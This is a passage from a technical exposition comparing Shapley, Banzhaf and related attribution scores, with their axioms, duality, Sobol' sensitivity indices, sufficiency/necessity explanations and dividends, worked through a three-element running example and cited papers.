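The slope for A is x_B + x_C − x_B·x_C, which becomes g(p) = 2p − p². The slope for B is x_A · (1 − x_C), which becomes g(p) = p(1 − p). This is the probability that A is present and C is absent, the only case where B makes a difference. C has the same curve as B.

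| p | g(p) for A | g(p) for B and for C | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | addition score |
| 1/4 | 7/16 | 3/16 | |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Banzhaf value |
| 3/4 | 15/16 | 3/16 | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | removal score |
| average over all p | 2/3 | 1/6 | Shapley value |

The last row comes from integrating over p from 0 to 1. For A, the integral of 2p − p² is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For B, the integral of p − p² is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

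The integral gives the Shapley value because, if each element arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely. If i arrives at time p, each other element has already arrived with probability p, so the expected contribution of i is g(p). Averaging over i's possible arrival times gives the integral. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) credit Okhrati and Lipani (*A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, 2020) with first using this identity to estimate Shapley values by sampling.

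With two elements, g is a straight line from the addition score to the removal score. It is 1 − p in OR and p in AND. A straight line's value at its midpoint equals its average, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal, and both are ½ in these two systems. With three or more elements, g can be curved, so the two values can differ.

Marichal and Mathonet give another interpretation of the difference, in which the experimenter doesn't know how likely the elements are to be present. If each element has its own independent, unknown probability, averaging over all possible values of those probabilities gives the Banzhaf value. If all the elements share one unknown probability, the same averaging gives the Shapley value. With a shared probability, finding one element present makes the others more likely to be present too, so nearly empty and nearly full systems come up more often. Shapley weights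 would therefore suit patient records that tend to be either almost complete or almost blank, while Banzhaf weights would suit records whose fields go missing independently, each about half the time.

### Other weights over p

The construction does not require p = ½. A *weighted Banzhaf value* evaluates g at another probability or gives each element its own, as *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) does. In the running example, suppose that A never fails, B works half the time and C works 90% of the time. B then scores 1 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.1, because it matters only when C is down, while C scores 1 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. An engineer deciding which backup to maintain might find these scores more useful than two equal ones. However, they depend on the chosen probabilities as well as on v, which treats B and C identically.

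Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, keep the average over p but make some values of p count for more than others. They weight each p in proportion to

p^(β − 1) · (1 − p)^(α − 1)

which is the density of the beta distribution. With α = β = 1 the weights are uniform and the result is the ordinary Shapley value. Raising α favours small coalitions and raising β favours large ones. If α stays at 1 and β keeps growing, the score approaches the removal score. If α and β grow together, the weight gathers around p = ½ and the score approaches the Banzhaf value.

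| Weighting over p | Score of A | Score of B and of C |
|---|---|---|
| all at p = 0 (addition score) | 0 | 0 |
| α = 4, β = 1 | 1/3 | 2/15 |
| α = 1, β = 1 (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| all at p = ½ (Banzhaf value) | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| α = 1, β = 4 | 14/15 | 2/15 |
| all at p = 1 (removal score) | 1 | 0 |

A's score varies a lot with the weighting because A becomes more useful as more backups are present. B's score stays low throughout.

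Kwon and Zou had a statistical reason to prefer small coalitions when the elements are training examples. Adding one example to a large training set hardly changes the model, so the example's marginal contribution is small compared with the noise. They mislabelled 10% of the examples in sets of 200. Marginal contributions to small training sets clearly separated the mislabelled examples from the clean ones, but the two groups overlapped once the training sets exceeded about 150 examples. The argument doesn't carry over easily to input features, where the nearly empty coalitions are least like the training data.

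### What the axioms demand

Shapley started from a list of properties that a fair division should have, called *axioms*, rather than from random orders. He proved that only one formula satisfies them all. Gevaert and Saeys collect the axioms that matter for attribution.

| Axiom | What it demands of the scores |
|---|---|
| Linearity | If v is a weighted sum of two value functions, each score is the same weighted sum of the two separate scores. |
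| Null player | An element that never changes v scores 0. |
| Dummy | An element that adds the same amount to every coalition scores that amount. |
| Monotonicity | If adding elements never lowers v, no score is negative. |
| Symmetry | Two elements that are interchangeable in v get equal scores. |
| Anonymity | Relabelling the elements changes nothing except the labels on the scores. |
| Efficiency | The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). |
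| 2-efficiency | If two elements merge into one, the new element scores the sum of their old scores. |

The names are not standard. Many authors use "dummy" for the weaker null player axiom as well, and "symmetry" for the stronger anonymity axiom.

Adding the axioms one at a time produces the hierarchy of scores described earlier. Linearity alone gives the broadest class, and the null player axiom narrows it to weighted sums of marginal contributions. Adding dummy and monotonicity gives the probabilistic values, which need not satisfy symmetry or efficiency (*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, 2026). Adding anonymity gives the semivalues, which include the removal, addition, Shapley and Banzhaf scores, so all four satisfy the first six axioms in the table. The Shapley value is the only efficient semivalue, and the Banzhaf value is the only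 2-efficient one.

The loss on a dataset is the average of the losses on its examples, so by linearity a feature's score for the dataset is the average of its scores for the individual examples. Covert and colleagues use this to relate SAGE to the version of SHAP that explains the loss on one prediction.

All these guarantees concern v, which depends on the removal method. In the loan example, averaging over the conditional distribution turned the income band and the tax band into an OR system. Both averages then give the tax band ½, although the model never uses the tax band. The null player axiom does not prevent this, because the tax band changes v. Gevaert and Saeys cite research that found the game-theoretic axioms a poor guide to how explanation methods behave in practice, and they formulate a second set of axioms about the model's own function.

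### How the last axiom determines the value

Changing one step in the proof that Shapley's formula is unique produces the Banzhaf value. The proof starts with an AND system, in which v = 1 when all r members of some set are present and v = 0 otherwise. Elements outside the set never change v, so they score 0. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal scores. Efficiency requires these scores to add up to 1, so each member gets 1/r.

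Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of AND systems, so linearity determines the scores for all the rest. The running example is

AND(A, B) + AND(A, C) − AND(A, B, C)

The last term is subtracted because the first two add up to 2 when all three elements are present. A appears in all three terms and gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔. B appears in the first and last terms and gets ½ − ⅓ = ⅙.

The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. Merging two members of an AND system with r members leaves an AND system with r − 1 members. The merged element must score twice what each member scored before, so every extra member halves the score. The dummy axiom gives the only member of a one-member system a score of 1. Each member therefore scores 1, ½, ¼ or ⅛ in a system of one, two, three or four members, and 1/2ʳ⁻¹ in general. In the running example, A gets ½ + ½ − ¼ = ¾ and B gets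 ½ − ¼ = ¼, which are their Banzhaf values.

Averaging over random orders gives efficiency because each step in an order starts from the value at which the previous step ended. The contributions in any one order therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), and so do the players' average contributions over orders. Conversely, Gevaert and Saeys report a theorem by Robert Weber that a probabilistic value is efficient only if it is an average over orders, possibly with unequal weights.

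The fair coin explains 2-efficiency in a similar way. When i and j are separate elements, each joins with the other absent half the time and present half the time. Adding their expected contributions to a coalition S of the remaining elements gives

½[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] + ½[v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i})]

The terms with only i or only j present cancel, which leaves v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), the contribution of the merged pair. With a biased coin, these terms would not generally cancel.

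### Merging B and C

The choice of elements is often arbitrary. A researcher can score two attention heads separately or as one component, and a date as one feature or as day, month and year. Merging B and C in the running example into a single element BC turns the system into an AND of A and BC.

| | A before merging | A after merging | B and C before merging, in total | BC after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
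| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The merger raises the pair's share of the Shapley total by half, although the system hasn't changed. Under the Banzhaf value, the pair keeps its total, but A falls from 3/4 to 1/2, because 2-efficiency preserves only the total of the merged pair and not the scores of other elements. It doesn't preserve the totals of larger groups either. In an AND of three elements, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, for a total of 3/4, but merging all three into one element gives a score of 1. Naudot and colleagues warn that grouping elements creates a new game and that scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. The Banzhaf total of a single merged pair is the exception.

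### Should the scores add up when nothing is being paid out?

When partners divide a profit, they need efficiency because the payments have to add up to the money available. Attribution usually involves no payments. Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is therefore not essential in machine learning, and that the required total may be neither sensible nor verifiable in practice. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, add that a model's performance often has no direct relation to money, and that tasks such as finding bad training data use only the ranking of the scores. Doubling every Shapley value would break efficiency without changing the ranking.

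*Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) notes that efficiency was never considered essential in the study of voting power, as it was in the study of cost sharing. It also objects to the feature orderings on which efficiency rests, questioning why it should matter whether a model receives "man, 40" or "40, man". This objection is weaker than it looks, because the Shapley value favours no order and Faigle and Grabisch derive its weights from coalition sizes alone.

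The usual argument for the Shapley value depends on requiring efficiency. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) observes that people who apply the value to training data almost always justify it as the only one that satisfies the axioms. Without efficiency, all the semivalues satisfy the remaining axioms, including the removal and addition scores.

A ranking doesn't need efficiency, as doubling the scores shows, but it can still depend on the choice of weights. Suppose an element D always adds 0.3 to v, while E, F and G together add 1, but only when all three are present. Both values give D 0.3. The Shapley value gives each of the others 1/3, so D ranks last, while the Banzhaf value gives each of them 1/4, so D ranks first. In practice the disagreement may often be small. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes the two rankings of features in tree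 models as often similar.

Efficiency matters more to someone who reads the scores as amounts. In an AND of ten elements, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512. The ten scores add up to about 0.02, so a reader might conclude that no element contributes much, although removing any one of them destroys the behaviour. The total can also be far too large. If 101 classifiers decide by majority vote, each has a Banzhaf value of about 0.08, the probability that the other 100 split evenly, and the scores add up to about 8 for a behaviour worth 1. The Shapley values are 1/10 and 1/101, which can be read as shares because they add up to 1 in each example. Dividing each Banzhaf value by their sum would also make the scores add up to 1, but the divisor depends on v, so the result is no longer linear or 2-efficient. In the running example, the rescaled scores are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and merging B and C raises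 their total from 2/5 to 1/2.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, defend efficiency on similar grounds. They argue that scores for groups of interacting features can become quite unintuitive when the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. They cite examples in which the sum of these scores grows without limit as features are added, even though v stays bounded.

However, scores can add up to the correct total without being sensible. Liu and colleagues describe a rule that takes little compute, called the centre of the imputation set, which gives each element v({i}) and divides the rest of v(N) equally. It is efficient and symmetric. In the running example it gives A, B and C ⅓ each, and if the useless element D is added, it gives all four ¼. Another rule they describe, FESP, mixes v({i}) with v(N \ {i}) and adjusts the mixture until the total is correct. In the running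 example, its formula gives B and C ½ each and A nothing, although A is the only element without which the behaviour cannot occur. Both rules use only the values of nearly empty and full or nearly full systems, where neither B nor C makes a difference on its own.

Kwon and Zou also prove that two semivalues with the same total for every v must be identical. Requiring a semivalue to be efficient, so that its scores always add up to v(N) − v(∅), therefore fixes its weights. Kwon and Zou had to give up efficiency to reduce the influence of large, noisy training sets.

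## Is the average a compromise between necessity and sufficiency?

With two elements, the average is an exact compromise, because the Shapley and Banzhaf values are both halfway between the addition and removal scores. With more elements, most of the weight moves to coalitions that neither score uses, and the average can be close to one of the two scores or outside the range between them.

### How much weight the two tests keep

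For n elements, the addition and removal scores together carry 2/n of the Shapley weight and 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the Banzhaf weight.

| Number of elements | Share of the Shapley weight | Share of the Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 12 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2% | practically 0 |

With twelve elements, an element's Shapley value is 1/6 of the midpoint between its necessity and sufficiency scores plus 5/6 of an average of its contributions to coalitions with one to ten members. Its Banzhaf value is the plain average of 2,048 contributions, which include those two scores.

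The necessity and sufficiency tests can constrain the averages only loosely, as a contrived example shows. Suppose that one of twelve elements adds 1 to the empty coalition and to the set of the other eleven, but nothing to any other coalition. Both tests give it a score of 1, but its Shapley value is 1/6 and its Banzhaf value is about 0.001. If it instead adds nothing to those two coalitions and 1 to every other, both tests give it 0, but its Shapley value is 5/6 and its Banzhaf value is about 0.999.

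### When the average lies between the two scores

Real systems are usually more regular than that, and the average is guaranteed to lie between the two scores if the value function is convex or concave. Under the standard definitions, given in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2018), a value function is *convex* if an element's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows, and *concave* if it never rises. AND is convex because an element contributes only when all the others are present, and OR is concave because an element contributes only when all the others are absent.

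In a convex system, the addition score is an element's smallest marginal contribution and the removal score is its largest. In a concave system, the reverse is true. In both cases, any weighted average of the contributions lies between the two scores.

The condition can hold for one element and fail for another. In the running example, where the behaviour needs A together with B or C, adding other elements never lowers A's contribution, so A's averages lie between its two scores. B's contribution rises when A is added and falls when C is then added, so the guarantee does not apply to B. Its Shapley average is 1/6 and its Banzhaf average is 1/4, although it scores 0 on both tests.

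It is not enough for the elements to work well together. Pintér gives an example of a *superadditive* system, in which any two groups with no elements in common are worth at least as much together as the sum of their separate worths. The system has three elements, P, Q and R. Each is worth 0 alone, P and Q are worth 3 together, P and R are worth 1, Q and R are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. The scores are as follows.

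| Element | Addition score | Removal score | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5/4 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 3/2 | 7/4 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Q's Shapley and Banzhaf values both lie between its two scores. P's Shapley value equals its removal score, and its Banzhaf value is higher. R is like B, since it helps when only P or Q is present but adds nothing when both are.

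A weaker condition is enough for the Shapley and Banzhaf values, because they depend only on an element's average contribution at each coalition size. These averages must rise or fall steadily with size, but individual contributions need not. Training examples may often come close to meeting this condition, since one more example tends to matter less as the training set grows.

An average that lies between the two scores can still be far from their midpoint. In the earlier AND of ten elements, the Shapley value is 1/10 and the Banzhaf value is 1/512, both far below the midpoint of ½. An OR of ten elements has the same averages, although its addition score is 1 and its removal score is 0. In both cases the average is close to whichever score is zero, because an element of a large AND or OR makes no difference to most coalitions.

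### Shares of variance and the Sobol' indices

Engineers who study computer simulations face another form of the same problem when they ask how much of the variation in an output comes from each uncertain input, such as a temperature or a flow rate. They usually answer it with two measures called Sobol' indices. Owen and Prieur (2016) relate both to the Shapley value in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*.

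Let v(S) be the variance that the inputs in S explain, meaning the variance of the best prediction of the output from those inputs alone. The empty set explains none of the output's variance, and the full set explains all of it. The *first-order index* of an input is the variance it explains by itself, which is its addition score. The *total index* is the variance that remains unexplained when every other input is known, which is its removal score. Engineers usually divide both indices by the output's variance.

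If the inputs are independent, the variance splits into one nonnegative component for each group of inputs. The component of {1, 2}, for example, is the variance that arises only from combining inputs 1 and 2. The variance v(S) is the sum of the components of all groups within S. Adding input j to S adds the components of all groups that contain j and otherwise only members of S. A larger S allows more such groups, and their components are nonnegative, so the contribution of j never falls. This v is therefore convex, and the Shapley value lies between the first-order and total indices.

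Owen and Prieur credit the result to an earlier paper by Owen, which also gives the exact formula. Each component is divided equally among the inputs in its group, and the Shapley value of j is the sum of j's shares. The first-order index includes only the component of j alone, while the total index counts in full every component that involves j. By convexity, the Banzhaf value also lies between these two indices, but it gives each member of a group of r inputs 1/2ʳ⁻¹ of the group's component instead of 1/r.

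The running example can illustrate the range if independent fair coins switch its inputs A, B and C on or off. The output is 1 when A and at least one of B and C are on. The table gives each measure as a share of the output's variance.

| Input | First-order index | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| B, and likewise C | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

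B now scores above zero on both tests. Here v describes how the output varies over all settings of the inputs, including those with C off, while the earlier v described a single case with all three elements present. The guarantee holds for explained variance, whose components cannot be negative, but not for the explanation of a single prediction, even when the features are independent.

The guarantee fails when the inputs are dependent, because the variance no longer splits into nonnegative components of this kind. If two inputs are correlated, each can partly stand in for the other, so together they explain less than their separate contributions suggest. Iooss and Prieur (2017) work out the case of normally distributed inputs in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*.

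With two inputs, the Shapley value is still the midpoint, but the indices can change places. Suppose that the output is simply X₁, and that X₂ has the same variance and a correlation of ρ with X₁. As shares of the output's variance, the scores are:

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 − ρ² | 1 − ρ²/2 |
| X₂ | ρ² | 0 | ρ²/2 |

The total index is now the smaller of the two. The system behaves like a partial OR, because X₂ preserves some of the information when X₁ is unknown. Negative correlation can have the opposite effect. For the output X₁ + X₂, where X₂ has twice the standard deviation of X₁, the total index is larger when the correlation is between −0.8 and 0, and smaller at all other nonzero correlations.

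With three inputs, the Shapley value can fall outside the range. In Iooss and Prieur's example, the output is X₁ + X₂·X₃, where X₁ and X₃ have correlation ρ and X₂ is independent of both. If each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ² = ½, the output has variance 2 and the contributions of X₃ are as follows.

| Inputs already known | Variance that X₃ adds |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| X₁ | 0 |
| X₂ | 3/2 |
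| X₁, X₂ | 1/2 |

The first-order and total indices of X₃ are both ½, but its Shapley value is 7/12 and its Banzhaf value is 5/8. X₃ resembles B in the running example. It becomes more useful when X₂ is known, because the two are multiplied, and less useful when X₁ is known, because they carry overlapping information. Iooss and Prieur show that the Shapley value of X₃ exceeds both indices when the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is between about 0.65 and 0.77 in absolute value.

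They also prove that the Shapley value does stay between the indices, whichever is larger, if two dependent inputs affect the output separately from a third, independent one. The third input then has no effect on what the other two contribute, so each of those two has in effect only two marginal contributions, as in a two-element system.

Owen and Prieur nevertheless prefer the Shapley value for dependent inputs. A competing approach, which extends the splitting of variance to dependent inputs, can give an input negative importance and can't be used even for correlated normal inputs. The Shapley value is never negative here, because knowing more inputs never reduces the variance explained. Iooss and Prieur add that an input with a Shapley value close to zero matters little through its own effect, its interactions or its correlations, so an engineer can fix it at some value without much loss.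 A large Shapley value is harder to use, because it doesn't show whether the input acts by itself or only in combination with others.

The same reasoning applies to any v that never falls when elements are added. All the marginal contributions are then zero or positive, so their average can be zero only if every one of them is. An element can score zero on both the removal and addition tests and still have a positive marginal contribution elsewhere, as B shows. If some contributions are negative, however, they can cancel positive ones, so the average can also be zero when individual contributions are not.

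### Exchanging removal and addition

Owen and Prieur cite a finding by Song and colleagues that the Shapley values stay the same if v(S) is instead the variance that remains when all inputs outside S are known. This is an instance of a general symmetry. For any value function v, the *dual game* is

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N \ S)

While v(S) is the value the system reaches with only S present, v*(S) is the value it loses when S is removed. To see how the scores change, let i join a coalition S in the dual game. Its marginal contribution is

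v*(S ∪ {i}) − v*(S) = v(N \ S) − v(N \ (S ∪ {i}))

Let T be the set of all elements other than i that are not in S. Then N \ S = T ∪ {i} and N \ (S ∪ {i}) = T, so the right-hand side is v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). The contribution of i to S in the dual game therefore equals its contribution to T in the original game.

Every coalition S without i is paired with exactly one T, and if S has s members, T has n − 1 − s. The empty coalition is therefore paired with the coalition of all the elements except i, so the addition score in each game is the removal score in the other.

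The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so this rearrangement leaves it unchanged. The Shapley weight of S is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Replacing s with n − 1 − s gives (n − 1 − s)!s!/n!, which is the same number, so the Shapley value is also unchanged. If one researcher measures what each set of elements achieves and another measures the damage from removing it, they will calculate identical scores, provided they simulate absence in the same way.

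The proof is shorter if we use the curve g(p), the expected contribution of i when each other element is present with probability p. Duality reverses the curve, moving its value at p to 1 − p, so the average over all p and the value at ½ stay the same. The score at any other p generally changes, so a weighted Banzhaf value with p = 0.9 favours necessity, and one with p = 0.1 favours sufficiency.

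*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) describes what the dual game means in voting. A coalition wins in v if it can pass a proposal, and it wins in the dual game v* if it can block one, because the members outside it cannot win by themselves. The Shapley value gives a member the same power in both games, a property Abe calls *self-duality*. Abe shows that assuming self-duality allows a weaker version of an axiom called transfer, which requires that adding the same collection of winning coalitions always changes the members' scores by the same amounts. The weaker version applies only to games in which no member has a veto.

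A self-dual score treats necessity and sufficiency equally, but that alone does not make it reasonable. Abe mentions a rule that averages each player's contribution over one fixed order of the players and its reverse. The rule is self-dual and efficient, but in the running example, using the order A, B, C and its reverse, it gives A and B ½ each and C nothing, even though B and C are interchangeable.

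### Two systems with identical scores

Taking the dual of the running example turns "A with B or C" into "A alone, or B with C".

| Elements present | A with B or C | A alone, or B with C |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

In the system on the left, nothing can replace A, but A achieves nothing alone. On the right, A is enough alone, but B and C can replace it. The averages are the same in both.

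| Score | A with B or C | A alone, or B with C |
|---|---|---|
| Addition score of A | 0 | 1 |
| Removal score of A | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Banzhaf value of A | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Addition and removal scores of B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value of B | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf value of B | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Deleting A destroys the behaviour in one system and changes nothing in the other, and an engineer cannot tell from the scores which will happen. Abe uses the same pair of games with any number of players. With ten players, A has a Shapley value of 9/10 and the others have 1/90 each, whether the system cannot do without A or the other nine together can replace it.

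More measurements or more precise estimates would not help, because the exact scores are identical in the two systems. Any self-dual score has this limitation, including the midpoint between the removal and addition scores, which gives A a score of ½ in both. Reporting the removal and addition scores separately distinguishes the systems through A, but still shows no difference for B and C. Interaction scores for pairs of elements can also distinguish the systems. The even-handedness of self-dual scores may be what someone wants when dividing credit, but it is a serious defect when deciding what to remove.

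### Average added sufficiency, or average added necessity?

Watson and colleagues interpret the Shapley value in terms of sufficiency alone. Their v(S) is the probability of the outcome when the features in S are held fixed, which measures how sufficient S is. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount by which adding it to a random set of other features increases that set's sufficiency.

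Duality gives the Shapley value a second, equally accurate reading. In the same setting, v*(S) is the drop in the probability of the outcome when the features in S are redrawn and the rest keep their values. This drop measures how necessary S is, in the sense of the removal test. Since v and v* have the same Shapley value, a feature's Shapley value is also the average increase in necessity when the feature is added to a random set.

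Watson and colleagues measure necessity as the probability that a factor is present given the outcome, which does not fit this symmetry. "Without the factor, no outcome" and "if the outcome, then the factor" are logically equivalent, but they point out that the corresponding probabilities can differ. Duality exchanges sufficiency only with the kind of necessity in the first statement.

They also doubt that averaging over every subset is useful, since many subsets are irrelevant to the outcome. Their alternative, LENS, searches for factors whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. It keeps a factor only if no simpler one also passes, then reports the coverage of the kept factors, which is how often at least one of them is present when the outcome occurs. Raising the threshold excludes more factors, which tends to lower coverage.

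A list of minimal sufficient sets distinguishes the two dual systems. If a sufficient set is minimal when none of its proper subsets is sufficient, the list for "A with B or C" is {A, B} and {A, C}, and the list for its dual is {A} and {B, C}. This kind of explanation can be longer, because a system with n elements always has n Shapley values but can have a very large number of minimal sufficient sets when n is large.

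### Searching for one set that passes both tests

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* combines the two properties explicitly. It measures how far a set S falls short of each:

- sufficiency error = the distance between v(S) and v(N)
- necessity error = the distance between v(N \ S) and v(∅)

The method then looks for the set, up to a chosen size, that minimises

α × sufficiency error + (1 − α) × necessity error

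where α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1 only sufficiency counts, and at α = 0 only necessity. Neither error can be negative, so a combined error of ε limits the sufficiency error to ε/α and the necessity error to ε/(1 − α). At α = ½, each is at most 2ε.

The paper also proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap if the tolerance is small and one of the sets keeps its property when features are added to it. If the two sets shared no features, the whole sufficient set would remain after the necessary set was removed. The remaining features would then have to reproduce both the full prediction and the baseline, which is impossible if those two values are far enough apart. In the running example, the smallest sufficient sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, the smallest necessary sets are {A} and {B, C}, and each of these sufficient sets overlaps with each of the necessary sets.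 If both sets keep their properties when enlarged, their union is both sufficient and necessary.

Replacing v with its dual exchanges the two errors. In "A with B or C", the set {A} has a sufficiency error of 1 and a necessity error of 0, for a combined error of α. In the dual system, the combined error is 1 − α. These are equal at α = ½, so when this method weights the two properties equally, it cannot distinguish a system from its dual, and neither can the averages. A researcher can still tell the two systems apart by changing α or reporting the errors separately.

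One theorem in the paper connects the search to the Shapley value. It treats S as one player and all the remaining features as the other, and it gives each coalition a value equal to minus its distance from the full prediction. With two players, the Shapley value of S is the midpoint between its addition and removal scores. The theorem claims that

Shapley value of S ≥ (distance between v(N) and v(∅)) − (combined error of S)

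so that a search for a small combined error is also a search for a player with a large guaranteed Shapley value.

The October 2024 version states the theorem for every α, but its proof establishes only the case α = ½. The proof starts from the two-player formula, in which both scores have a weight of ½, and uses the triangle inequality to replace the removal score with a bound involving the necessity error. Both errors therefore also have a weight of ½. OR and AND show that other weights fail. In both systems, the distance between v(N) and v(∅) is 1 and {A} has a Shapley value of ½.

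| System | Sufficiency error of {A} | Necessity error of {A} | Claimed lower bound | Claim fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | α | α is above ½ |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 − α | α is below ½ |

The discussion after the theorem mentions only the weight ½, so the slip barely affects the argument. At that weight, the bound is exact whenever v(N \ S) lies between v(∅) and v(N). But the theorem concerns the score of S as a merged player, which can differ from the sum of its members' Shapley values. In the running example, {A, B} scores 1 as a merged player against C, while the Shapley values of A and B add up to 5/6.

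In the paper's experiments on tabular data, the features selected for an explanation depended on α, the weight given to sufficiency. The researchers used a synthetic regression problem and data on Californians' incomes, each with ten features, and selected up to three, six or nine features for each of 100 cases. With a limit of three, the selected features changed steadily as α increased from 0 to 1. With a limit of six, they changed quickly as soon as α rose above 0 and more slowly afterwards. With a limit of nine on the regression problem, they barely changed until α passed 0.8 and then changed sharply. A researcher who wants a compromise therefore has to choose how much each property counts.

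### Brain scans and smiles

The same paper compares a direct search for sufficient or necessary regions with several widely used explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and two methods based on the Shapley value, GradientSHAP and h-Shap. The researchers rescaled each method's pixel scores, kept the pixels scoring above a threshold, and measured both errors of the resulting set over a range of thresholds.

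The first test used a classifier that detects brain bleeding in CT scans. On 20 scans that the classifier had labelled positive, many existing methods found small sufficient sets at low thresholds, but none found necessary sets. Only the searches that included the necessity error found those.

Pictures of the regions suggest why the two kinds of set differ. In the many scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient sets marked one or two of them but never all, while the necessary sets included at least part of every one. This is an OR system, in which any one haemorrhage can support the diagnosis, so a set must cover them all to be necessary. In one scan, masking every haemorrhage lowered the classifier's output to about 0.64, which is also its output for the average training image. Because this baseline is high, a region can be necessary by the paper's definition even if the classifier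 still favours a diagnosis of bleeding without it.

The second test used a classifier that detects smiles in celebrity photographs, applied to 100 images of smiling faces. Many existing methods again found sufficient sets but not necessary ones. The direct search for a sufficient set selected only the mouth. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and had a generative model redraw the mouth, it consistently drew another smile, because the remaining features still indicated one. The necessary set also included the dimples and eyes, and when the model redrew those as well, about half of the faces had no smile.

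The redundancy in the faces comes partly from the removal method, as with the income and tax bands earlier. The CT experiment replaced pixels with their average values instead of redrawing them, so its result does not depend on this effect.

Both tests were small and used one classifier each, and they do not show that exact Shapley values favour sufficiency. In a pure OR of three haemorrhages, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/3, so any threshold keeps all three or none. A threshold can keep only some of them if their scores differ, which could happen because the haemorrhages differ in size, the method approximates the Shapley value, or the haemorrhages interact with the rest of the image. The tests do show that a user cannot assume the highest-scoring pixels form a necessary set.

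### Requiring both properties at once

An average gives an element credit for passing either test. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. Its method, FANS, estimates how often both conditions hold together for inputs similar to the one being explained: disturbing a set of features changes the prediction, and disturbing the other features instead does not.

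They calculate this probability as a weighted sum of two terms, the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency. In each term, one of the two results is observed and the other is counterfactual. The cause here is the disturbance, not the feature, so the names can mislead. A "sufficient" disturbance is enough to change the prediction, which in the removal test is evidence that the feature is *necessary*.

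With a single input and complete removal, the measure gives A and B each a score of zero in both OR and AND. In OR, removing either one alone changes nothing. In AND, removing either one makes the behaviour disappear, so the effect is not specific to A or B. The pair {A, B} gets the full score in both systems. The Shapley and Banzhaf values instead split the credit equally between A and B.

FANS did better than existing methods on most measures across three image and three graph datasets. On two of the graph datasets, the researchers also tested it with one term removed at a time. Without the sufficiency term, keeping only the selected features preserved the prediction much less often. Without the necessity term, removing the selected features changed the prediction much less often. The researchers attribute this second drop to redundant features in the selection.

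## What does averaging hide about interactions, and can it be recovered?

The running example, in which the behaviour needs A and at least one of B and C, has the same Shapley and Banzhaf values as its dual, in which either A alone or B and C together are enough. The elements combine differently in the two systems, but the values don't show this. Recovering the difference requires separating the effect each element has by itself from the effect it has only in combination with others.

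### Splitting v into dividends

The *dividend* of a coalition S, written m(S), is the value that appears only when all of S is present. It equals v(S) minus the dividends of all the smaller subsets of S, starting with m(∅) = v(∅). For a pair, with AB as shorthand for {A, B}, this gives

m(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The dividends of all the subsets of S sum to v(S), so the dividends contain the same information as v. Tsai and colleagues call them the Möbius transform of v.

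In the running example, m(AB) = m(AC) = 1, m(ABC) = −1, and all the other dividends are 0. These are the same coefficients we got from writing the example as a sum of AND systems. m(ABC) is negative because B and C are redundant, so having both backups is no better than having one.

When i joins a coalition T, it completes every group made up of i and some members of T. Its marginal contribution is the sum of those groups' dividends, a special case of an identity in Gevaert and Saeys. Each of the four scores is therefore a weighted sum of the dividends of the groups that contain i. The weight on the dividend m(S) is the probability that the rest of S is already present when i joins.

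| Score of i | Weight of m(S) if S has s members | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addition score | 1 if s = 1, otherwise 0 | no other element is present |
| Removal score | 1 | every other element is present |
| Shapley value | 1/s | i is the last member of S to arrive in 1/s of all orders |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2ˢ⁻¹ | each of the other s − 1 members is present half the time |

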